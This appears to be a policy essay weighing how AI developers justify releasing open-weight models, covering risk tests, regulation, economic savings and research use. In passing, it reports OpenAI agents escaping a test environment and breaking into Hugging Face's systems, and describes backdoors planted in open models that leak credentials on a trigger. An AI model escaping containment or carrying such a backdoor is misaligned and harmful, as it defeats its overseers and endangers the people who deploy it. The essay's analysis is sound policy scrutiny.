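Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, could no longer use that excuse when it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026. The model has just over a trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that it scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the highest of any open-weight model.

The detailed table of contents in Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), has no heading about safety or risk. The report treats hacking as a skill to improve. Xiaomi gave the model real software with a known flaw and rewarded it for constructing an input that triggered the flaw. An automatic checker accepted an answer only if the program crashed in the right way and place. The researchers call this a foundation for developing exploits, and they measured the model on five hacking tests. The report does not state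 what score would have led Xiaomi to keep the weights private.

The training was also cheap. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks in a reinforcement learning run that cost $2.6 million. A proportional share would be about $100,000, although hacking tasks may take more or less computing than others. Xiaomi also published its training software and a set of practice environments so that other researchers could reproduce the work. This is a gain in openness, since Liesenfeld's index had found no training code for an earlier MiMo model, but the same software could help someone train the model further for attacks.

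Xiaomi did test carefully for cheating, because its models sometimes looked up the published solutions to programming exercises. The company had another AI agent search the exercises for loopholes repeatedly until the agent found none. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts during the final training run. Xiaomi clearly had staff who could run adversarial tests, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for why it published no argument about misuse.

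Xiaomi had published refusal scores for an earlier model. Its 2025 *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report* covers 500 test scenarios on subjects such as self-harm, harassment and fraud. MiMo broke the safety rules in 15.2% of cases, compared with 25.5% for the worst of the unnamed rival models. Xiaomi admitted that every model it tested had supplied usable code for a phishing attack. The listed subjects do not include biological or chemical weapons, and the report is inconsistent about whether it compares three models or four. Xiaomi also said that safety was one of the areas in which it trained version 2.5.

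### Inkling: a full argument with few numbers

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. In the model card, the company described tests for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks, and concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what open models already made possible. But the card's safety scores came only from two refusal tests. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

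Thinking Machines gave its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The two main benefits it claimed were that people could adapt models to their own work and could inspect and revise the assumptions built into them. It used existing open-weight models as its baseline, but also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI had left ease of use out of its estimate for gpt-oss.

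To test the model, Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained a version to comply with harmful requests. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI examined weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the outside testers found abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open models. The version trained to comply also performed at about the level of those models. The essay does not describe training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology or hacking, a further step that OpenAI took.

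The conclusion is plausible because Inkling trailed models that people could already download. In the card's table, it solved 63.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, while Z.AI's GLM-5.2 solved 82.7%. But the company published no figures from its weapons or hacking tests, so readers have to take its word on how Inkling compares in those areas, which matter most. The essay also came out after the weights, since it discusses Inkling-Small as already released. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates that release to July 30.

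Thinking Machines promised a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access and the conditions under which it would stop. The company proposes that developers offer monitored fine-tuning services before they publish weights. This is sensible, and it would also benefit Thinking Machines, which sells such a service.

### Four defences of saying little

For many releases, a developer could reasonably argue that the model is too small to pose much risk. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, and demanding a weapons study for the smallest would be wasteful. The argument does not apply to Grok-1, Falcon 180B and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which were among the largest open models of their time. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability, since Gemma 4 rivalled much larger models.

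Cost is a better excuse for a university group than for a company that publishes little risk justification. Expert baselines and experiments with human participants are expensive, but Casper and colleagues note that even an attack on a model designed to resist tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer that already runs hacking benchmarks could remove the model's refusals and run them again for little more than the cost of computing. Thinking Machines did this for its first model and also brought in four outside testers.

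Developers can also argue that equally capable models are already public. That argument fits Inkling and probably Grok 2.5, but it fits MiMo-V2.6-Pro less well, since no open model had scored higher on the general index. The safety of the earlier model may also be in doubt. Özcan and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's updated R1, which outscored Anthropic's Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a potential weapons risk and kept it closed. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that R1 was safe.

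The last defence is that safety is the job of whoever builds a product with the model. Like Google's and Mistral's arguments about liability and regulation, this argument addresses accidents but not a criminal who runs the model himself. Even honest deployers often lack information they need, such as where a model's behaviour came from. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The data sources section of Inkling's card mentions synthetic data but does not name Kimi. Chae and colleagues warn that, because of such gaps, users cannot tell whether a model inherited its refusals or biases from another.

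### What the law requires

Like the EU's AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25 operations, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act ties its strictest duties to the computing used in training. California's threshold is 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text, image or sound that the model learns from. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of pretraining, this gives about 7.6 × 10^24. For Inkling, with 41 billion and the 45 trillion tokens that Willison cites, it gives about 1.1 × 10^25. Inkling would therefore fall just above the European line and MiMo just below it, though Xiaomi's later training could push its model over. Both are far below California's threshold.

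A developer whose model is above the EU threshold must document its risk assessment for the EU's AI Office, but the Act does not require it to publish the full assessment. Below the threshold, a developer of an openly licensed model must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, neither of which concerns misuse. California's publication rules are stricter. Developers of models above its threshold must publish a transparency report no later than release, and the largest companies must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

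Elsewhere there is less regulation. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules in July 2025, the United States had only voluntary federal guidelines and Britain had no framework aimed at open-weight models. China's rules for public AI services do not govern downloads in other countries. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate acceptable use policy may have no legal force when a model has a standard licence such as Apache 2.0, because such licences grant very broad rights. Of the models they counted, 61.4% used permissive licences of this kind.

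## The benefits developers claimed and the evidence for them

Most developers published reasons for releasing their weights, including several developers that published little about risk. A dash in the table means the benefit played little or no part in the developer's public case. The Moonshot AI row relies on one engineer's personal post, and much of the Z.AI row comes from the framework that Z.AI staff helped write.

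| Developer | Research and scrutiny | Cost and innovation | Privacy and local control | Competition and spread of power | National advantage | Defence against attacks | Developer's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outsiders find flaws | Cheaper to run; economic growth | Data stays with the user | Prevents concentrated power | US leadership | Stronger defenders check attackers | Tools and chips built around its models |
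| OpenAI | Chain of thought open to study | Runs on one processor; helps emerging markets | Hosting on a customer's premises | — | "Democratic AI rails" | — | Brand, recruiting, outside developers |
| Google | Study of safety training | Lower costs for small developers | — | More competition | — | — | Cloud customers |
| Mistral | Public audits | Models adapted to the task | Customer controls data and guardrails | Alternative to an "oligopoly" | European independence | Models that help security teams | Paid access |
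| DeepSeek | Shared technical advances | Others build on its models | — | — | China as a contributor | — | Talent, reputation, API sales |
| Alibaba | Help for researchers | More AI applications | — | — | — | — | Cloud customers |
| Moonshot AI | Anyone can check its results | Outsiders supply tools | — | — | — | — | Reputation |
| Z.AI | Realistic attack tests | Wider adoption | — | Spread of power | — | Finding flaws in open-source code | — |
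| Thinking Machines | People can inspect built-in assumptions | Models adapted to users' work | — | — | — | — | — |

### Which benefits need the weights

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They pay a company that runs it for them, much as they would pay a developer to use a closed model. A cheap closed model would therefore give them some of the same benefits.

| Benefit | Cheap access to a closed model | Open model rented from a host | Weights on the user's own machines |
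|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | Yes, while the developer allows it | Yes, because hosts compete | Depends on hardware and use |
| Testing the model with prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom training and study of internals | Limited | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Keeping data in-house | No | No | Yes |
| Protection from being cut off | No | Partly, since users can change hosts | Yes |

Privacy and protection from being cut off are the strongest reasons to publish weights instead of selling cheap access. Low prices are a weaker reason, although customers of a closed developer have no other supplier of its model if it raises prices. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, but its customers could look for another host.

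### How much money open models save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the largest estimate of savings. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts and handled just under 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on the science benchmark GPQA.

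For each closed model in each week of that summer, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's usage to it in a simulation. The median saving was 70.6% of spending. They applied this to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025:

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

The headline figure is money that users could have saved but didn't. To estimate what open models were already saving people, Nagle and Yue removed them from the simulation and moved their users to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Across the whole market, that would have cost users between $350 million and $1.23 billion more, at most a twentieth of the headline figure.

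The larger estimate assumes that buyers should care only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue suggest other reasons for staying with a closed model, including reliability, the cost of switching and having a company to hold liable. They also acknowledge that users could have made some of the savings by moving to newer closed models. Because the simulation holds usage fixed, much of the saving could be money transferred from AI companies to their customers rather than new wealth. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi objects that if open developers trained their models on the outputs of closed ones, as some closed developers claim, closed developers paid part of the cost of those cheap models.

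The estimates could also be too low, because they leave out the benefits of fine-tuned models, models people run themselves, and ideas that spread from open models to other products. Nagle and Yue think these benefits may be larger than the ones they measured.

Nagle works at the Linux Foundation as well as MIT, and the paper's acknowledgements name no funder. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), he presented a Linux Foundation study that Meta had commissioned. Meta promoted the study in *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), which reported that 89% of organisations using AI used open-source AI in some form. Two-thirds of the organisations surveyed believed it was cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI. These figures show how common open-source AI was and what its users thought of it, but not how much it saved them. Meta also named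 Llama as an example of open-source AI driving growth, which brought new accusations of "open washing", according to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*. A second joint study by Meta and the foundation found that 76% of Indian start-ups used open-source AI (Linux Foundation, 2026).

### What people used in 2026

Use of hosted open models has grown quickly since Nagle and Yue collected their data. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz puts their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1%. At Vercel, which sells access to models, their share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, as Gillin (2026) reported in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Users are probably now getting some of the savings that had gone unclaimed. But both services attract software developers who can switch models easily, so use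 may have grown less elsewhere. Users of both services also send their data to a host, so this growth is not evidence that they gained privacy.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers. They found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. However, open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure, which 27% mentioned, while 26% mentioned security, privacy or compliance. A company that runs a model privately controls its data but is also responsible for protecting it.

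The bank Revolut reported one of the largest savings, saying its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from two leading closed products, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. A cheaper closed model might have saved part of that money.

### How far research depends on weights

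There is better evidence of what open weights make possible in research than of how much research would be lost without them. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for CSET, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned any of eight families of open models. They found 258 that needed the weights and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models.

They identified eight ways in which researchers use models. Five require the weights, including compressing a model and merging it with another. Some closed APIs let researchers fine-tune a model and examine its internals to a limited extent. Prompting needs only ordinary access, and researchers using closed models did almost nothing else.

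Miller and colleagues chose 258 papers whose research needed model weights. About two-thirds involved fine-tuning, and 27% examined the model's internals. In one study, researchers found that small changes to a single layer could make a model give unethical answers. In another, researchers designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. An ordinary closed API would not have allowed this work, but researchers can do many safety tests by prompting alone. Because of how the papers were chosen, these figures don't show what share of safety research depends on weights.

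The sample also suggests that much useful research doesn't need the newest weights. GPT-2, released in 2019, accounted for 49 of the 258 papers. Stanford researchers used it in 2021 to demonstrate a more efficient way of adapting models, and their paper has more than 4,000 citations. Most of the models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A developer that cites research as a reason to release a much larger model should therefore explain what researchers can't learn from smaller ones. One reason may be that some worrying behaviour, such as recognising safety tests, is easier to study in capable models.

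*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a much larger study by Dunivin at the University of Stuttgart, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models. In the first half of 2026, open-weight families appeared in 44.0% of papers that used one model family and 87.2% of papers that used several. The study covers all fields and includes papers that only prompted a model, so it shows how popular open models are with researchers but doesn't measure how many needed the weights. Dunivin attributes recent growth mainly to the quality and availability of Chinese models rather than a general turn towards open science.

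### What Hugging Face did in July 2026

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's response to an attack as evidence that they help defenders. OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into the company's systems between July 9 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried hosted commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, by its own estimate, did in hours what would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company's systems.

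Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Others have exaggerated this account. Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face as a company that had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities, but Hugging Face's disclosure described using GLM-5.2 only to analyse the attack. The company also used language models to detect the intrusion, but did not say which ones. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

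A hosted service could have solved part of the problem. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Such programmes can reduce refusals for approved defenders, but a company that hasn't been approved before an attack may lose time. Hugging Face would also have had to send its logs to an outside company, in this case the one whose agents had attacked it. Having the weights therefore gave Hugging Face an advantage. But this is one incident, reported by a company that relies on open models for its business and had the hardware to run a large one.

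### Power, national advantage and the developer's own gain

Open weights increase competition among hosts. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed ones. This supports the claim in the July 2026 industry letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least on price.

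Evidence that releasing weights spreads power is weaker. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university or a group of volunteers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power. That concern is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the future, which present usage figures can't settle.

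After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used Chinese open-weight models in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no observed link to China. The estimates cover only papers that used a single model family. Researchers seem to favour models from their own country, so publishing weights may do more to build a technical community at home than to win influence abroad. But Chinese models also have many users outside research. Mozilla found that Chinese developers had built seven of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August. Neither finding shows that a country gains more from its models than its rivals do.

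Developers' claim that they themselves benefit from releasing weights is easier to believe because they have kept paying to do it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to build an economic model of how developers choose their degree of openness. They estimated that the short-term gains cover less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must expect further gains later. This fits Liang's comments about talent and Zuckerberg's about tools and chips.

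### Marginal benefit

Developers who defend a release by citing its marginal risk could also judge its marginal benefit, which is what it gives people beyond what they could already get from other models, hosted or downloadable.

In a hypothetical example, open models together save their users $1 billion a year. If one of them disappeared, its users would switch to the next best model and pay $20 million more. That model's marginal savings are $20 million, although its developer could truthfully say that open models save people $1 billion. Nagle and Yue's reverse simulation estimates the effect of removing all open models together, so the value of a typical single release should be much smaller than their $350 million to $1.23 billion.

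Developers have rarely made this adjustment. Thinking Machines measured Inkling's risks against existing open-weight models, but people could already adapt and inspect those models. Google argued that larger open models made Gemma's added risk negligible, but did not consider how many of Gemma's benefits those models already provided. The Hugging Face case supports having a model like GLM-5.2 available, but it doesn't show that defenders needed GLM-5.3.

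Some claims concern what a particular release added. OpenAI could cite its model's strong reasoning on a single processor, Google the research tools it built around Gemma 2, and Mistral the availability of a large model from a European supplier. Outsiders can check such claims by asking who switched to the model and what they can now do that they couldn't before. Download counts alone don't show this, because people may have downloaded the model instead of another.

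Judging by Dunivin's figures, a new model family can add fairly little for researchers. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 22.0% of single-family papers, gpt-oss in 0.7% and Kimi in 0.1%. Among papers that used several families, gpt-oss appeared in 6.4% and Kimi in 4.8%. Researchers use extra families to check whether a result holds for more than one model, so even a model that isn't the best can be useful to them, while an attacker usually needs only the best one. This is a good argument for releasing models of modest ability, and developers could make more use of it.

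Small benefits can add up over many releases, just as small risks can. Counting only the latest release would miss much of the competition that made open models cheap. A developer can fairly compare the benefits and risks of all open models, or the benefits and risks that its own release adds. But if it compares the benefits of all open models with the added risk of one, the benefits will nearly always look larger.

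## How the risks were weighed, compared across the cases

Developers who defended a release by its marginal risk seldom judged its benefit on the same marginal basis. They also measured risk against such different baselines that their conclusions are hard to compare. The table summarizes each developer's main published case. It lists a risk as left out if the risk played little or no part in that case, even if the company studied it privately. In the last column, "asserted" means that the developer stated a verdict without showing its reasoning, and "implied" means that it argued the added risk was so small that any real benefit would outweigh it.

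| Developer | Risks counted | Risks left out | Baseline used | Tests after modification | Outside review | Weighing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 3, Muse Spark) | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons; later, loss of control | Everyday harms, in its release thresholds | Web search in 2024; a world without general-purpose AI in 2026 | Promised in 2026, but absent from the Muse Spark Open announcement | Apollo Research tested the closed Muse Spark | No |
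| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Biology, hacking, AI research | Fraud and harassment with altered copies | A fixed threshold, open models and o3 | Published in detail | Three reviewers, on the testing | Implied |
| Google (Gemma) | Deepfakes, disinformation, weapons, hacking | False claims about real people | Larger existing models | Described for the first Gemma only | None credited for Gemma 4 | Asserted |
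| Mistral (Large 4) | Hacking | Chemical and biological weapons | Closed models that attackers can jailbreak | Partners tried a version with reduced moderation | Partners and state authorities had early access | No |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Retraining for harm | Rival models' safety scores | None published | CAISI, after release | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | Unsafe content | Weapons, hacking | None stated | None published | None described | No |
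| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | None in detail | Weapons, hacking | None stated | None published | UK AISI and CAISI, before the weights came out | No |
| Z.AI (GLM-5.3) | Hacking | Chemical and biological weapons | Rival models' hacking scores | None published | Security partners before release; Anthropic and Irregular after | No |
| Thinking Machines (Inkling) | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Everyday harms from altered copies | Existing open models | Refusals removed; no figures published | Four organisations, before release | Implied |
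| Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) and xAI (Grok 2.5) | None | All | None stated | None published | None described | No |

No developer in the table estimated the benefits and the harms of a release and then compared them. Google said that Gemma's benefits outweighed its risks but put no size on either. The other fuller cases rely on thresholds, and a threshold test is a different calculation from a weighing:

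- threshold test: release if *R* < *T*
- weighing: release if Δ*B* > Δ*R*

Here *R* is the model's risk, *T* is the highest risk the developer will accept, and Δ*B* and Δ*R* are the benefit and the risk that the release adds. The threshold test doesn't include benefits, so a developer whose model passes can list them in the announcement without comparing them with anything.

There is a good reason to use thresholds when the feared outcome is something like a pandemic, since few people would want a company to accept a higher risk of one in exchange for cheaper software. But thresholds give odd results for models close to the line. A developer may release a nearly useless model just below it and withhold a very useful one just above it.

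A rough weighing is possible even when nobody knows the true risk. Suppose that a model would save its users $20 million a year more than the next best one, and that its developer fears an attack costing $100 billion. (Both figures are invented.) The release breaks even if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by

$20 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

The developer then has to argue only that the true chance is lower, and critics know which claim to dispute. But if the attack would cost $1 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 50,000, and nobody can turn a benchmark score into a probability that precise. The method also treats savings for the model's users as if they could make up for harm to strangers. Still, it would show readers what the developer was assuming, which the published cases mostly don't.

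### Choosing the baseline and judging one's own model

The baselines in the table were web search, a world without general-purpose AI, open models of various sizes and closed models, and each developer chose its own. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

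Their account of OpenAI is a little harsh. They write that the company found gpt-oss no more dangerous than existing models, whereas Wallace and colleagues said it might add a small amount of biological capability. METR's review shows that outside reviewers also changed some of the tests. But METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so the criticism still applies to that decision.

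Defenders of a moving baseline can rightly argue that a release changes only what people can do from that day on, and that a developer measuring from 2022 would blame its own model for what others have already published. But this doesn't explain why a developer should report only one comparison, since showing the result against both a fixed and a current baseline would take almost no extra work once the tests are done.

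Developers can also fairly say that they know their models best and can test them before anyone else. British and American evaluators showed with Kimi K3 that governments can test a model before its weights come out, at least when the developer launches a hosted version first. Most outside tests come after the weights are released. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites OCCULT, an evaluation by the American research organisation MITRE, as evidence of DeepSeek-R1's offensive hacking abilities. Such tests can correct a developer's account of its model, but they can't reverse the release.

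### Ten small steps

Assessing the marginal risk of each release, however honestly, can miss the cumulative risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if each one looks acceptable.

Take an invented case in which the risk of some attack stands at 100 units. Ten developers release models one after another, and each release adds 5% to the risk left by the last. The total is then

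100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163.

If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, every developer can truthfully report a 5% increase, yet the risk grows by about 63% in total. The tenth developer would find that larger increase if it measured from before the first release, but the first nine releases would have caused most of it.

The tenth developer can reasonably reply that if it alone holds back, the risk stays at 155 instead of rising to 163, and the public loses any benefits of its model. A marginal-risk argument can therefore be sound for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. A limit on the total risk would have to apply to all ten developers. To keep the whole increase below 20%, for example, each release could add no more than about 1.8%, and somebody would need to know in advance how many releases to expect.

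The arithmetic also leaves out defence. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, it would end up close to where it began. They may manage this in software, where they can patch the flaws a new model finds, but less easily in biology. Attackers may also replace old models with new ones, in which case the increases in risk would overlap. The 63% figure therefore shows how the method could mislead, but it isn't a forecast. Developers that rely on marginal risk should explain why they expect defences to keep pace, and few have.

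### What tests at release can miss

A developer tests a model once, but other people can keep improving it for years. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including further refinement and letting a model use more computing power to work through its answer. People who have the weights can use many of these techniques.

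Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and that training alone more than doubled the model's score on an exploit-building test. No test of GLM-5.2 as released in June would have revealed that such a gain was possible. An outsider would have needed a great deal of skill and computing to do the same, but would not have had to pay for a new model.

One reply is that better tools help defenders too, and that newer models usually overtake an old one before anyone has got the most out of it. A developer can also leave a margin for later gains, as OpenAI tried to do by simulating a well-funded attacker, but the right size for that margin is mostly guesswork. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous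 but not that it is safe. Closed developers have the same problem. Anthropic said of Claude Opus 4.6 that it may soon be difficult or impossible to clearly establish that a model is below the next capability threshold. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, though, Anthropic can still add safeguards if it turns out to be wrong.

### The harms that thresholds leave out

Safety frameworks and tests concentrate on mass casualties and large-scale hacking. Casper and colleagues describe a harm that is already common, the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material, for which modified open-weight image models have become the most widely used tools. They also mention thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and some variants trained specifically for malicious tasks.

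Most developers in the table could reply that they publish language models, which don't make such images, and that one more text model adds little to the fraud that scammers already commit. The first point is good where it applies. The second is plausible, but developers could test it and usually haven't. OpenAI, for example, already had an altered gpt-oss it could have used for such a test. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how serious they are is limited. A developer that leaves these harms out because it can't measure them is treating them as if they were zero.

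### The case for the defence

Defenders of open weights have three arguments that apply to nearly every release. They say that there is little evidence of serious harm, that criminals misuse closed models too, and that withholding weights also has drawbacks.

Evidence of catastrophic harm from downloaded language models is limited, and in 2024 NTIA found too little to justify restrictions. But Casper and colleagues point out that the spread and use of open models are hard to track, which makes cost-benefit analysis harder. A lack of reported cases is less reassuring for a model nobody can monitor than for one its host monitors. It is also weak evidence about the safety of image models, which have clearly caused harm.

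Closed models also get misused. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people used Anthropic's Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic found out partly because it runs the model itself, and it banned and reported the accounts. The case supports both sides of the debate over releasing weights, because keeping Claude closed did not keep out people with dangerous aims but did help Anthropic notice them.

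Developers also argue that closed weights may leak, as Meta told NTIA. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers. Closed developers should count theft as a real possibility, but for now it is a weak reason to treat a closed release like an open one.

Industry groups and campaigners for limited government have argued against restricting open models. A July 2026 industry letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within a day, and the list reached 77. CBS News reports that the letter conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. The Linux Foundation, which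 signed the letter, defends it in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* on the ground that people need to be able to understand and secure the AI they depend on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the greater danger is the harm government limits would do to innovation and liberty.

These arguments against a law are weaker as reasons to publish a particular model, because a general ban would remove every future open model, while a company that delays one release leaves people with all the others. Özcan and colleagues found that comprehensive evidence on what advanced open-weight AI contributes to the economy and society is also limited, so defenders who ask critics for proof of harm should expect to be asked for proof of benefit.

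Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". In a reply quoted by Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, said that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities and that a business must secure whatever system it deploys. Princen overstates the risk, because a weak open model can be far less dangerous than a strong closed one. Gilbert's advice is sound for honest businesses, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse.

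### Moving the burden to deployers

Microsoft and NVIDIA, which had both signed the letter, developed Gilbert's point in a joint paper in October 2026. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, introduced the paper for Microsoft as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper's main claim is that a system's risk depends not only on its openness but also on what an organisation uses the model for and the safeguards around it. The provider of a closed model usually supplies many of those safeguards, while an organisation that runs downloaded weights may have to supply them itself.

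The paper groups 30 types of risk under five headings, which are bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection and the way people interact with AI. It gives deployers three main pieces of advice:

- Establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, by using a cryptographic signature to check that the file matches the one its developer published. If there is no signature, record the model's integrity as an open risk.
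- Put controls around the model that can change quickly, such as filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, because retraining may lag behind new threats.
- Keep watching after deployment for new variants, new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities.

The advice about origins addresses a danger that most developers barely mention when they justify releasing weights. The security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model through a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A company could run thousands of ordinary tests on such a copy and never activate the backdoor.

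The guidance is sensible for honest businesses, and it also corrects the estimate of how much they save by using open models. A company that switches to a cheaper open model has to pay for filters, monitoring and staff that a closed provider might have included, so it saves less than the difference in price. But NVIDIA and Microsoft have an interest in leaving safeguards to the companies that use the models, since NVIDIA profits when organisations run their own models and Microsoft sells security products.

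More importantly, the guidance can't stand in for a developer's own justification, because a hostile deployer will skip every control on the list.

On December 1, NVIDIA followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating models and retraining them to reduce the risks found. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the shared risk categories now feed a public safety index run by Artificial Analysis. The index tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. This is better than measuring only how often a model refuses, but the index is still more useful to buyers than to people judging what an altered copy could do.

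### Naming the attacker

For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang read the safety policies of 12 developers as they stood in April 2026 and collected every description of the attackers they feared. The descriptions varied widely. The American company Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. OpenAI's biology threshold referred to novices with a basic technical background, and Google's to actors with low to medium resources. Cohere, NAVER and NVIDIA described no attacker for either weapons or hacking. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish weights, were largely missing from public discussion of the subject.

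Two companies can therefore seem to measure the same risk while imagining quite different people. Zhang compares this with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where six agencies that had chosen different things to measure often disagreed. The suggested remedy is to describe the attacker on six scales before running any tests:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
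| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing tools | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | None relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
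| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Operational infrastructure has four tiers and the rest have five, which allows 12,500 profiles. No developer could test them all, so the value is in making developers state which ones they chose, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't change the question to fit the results.

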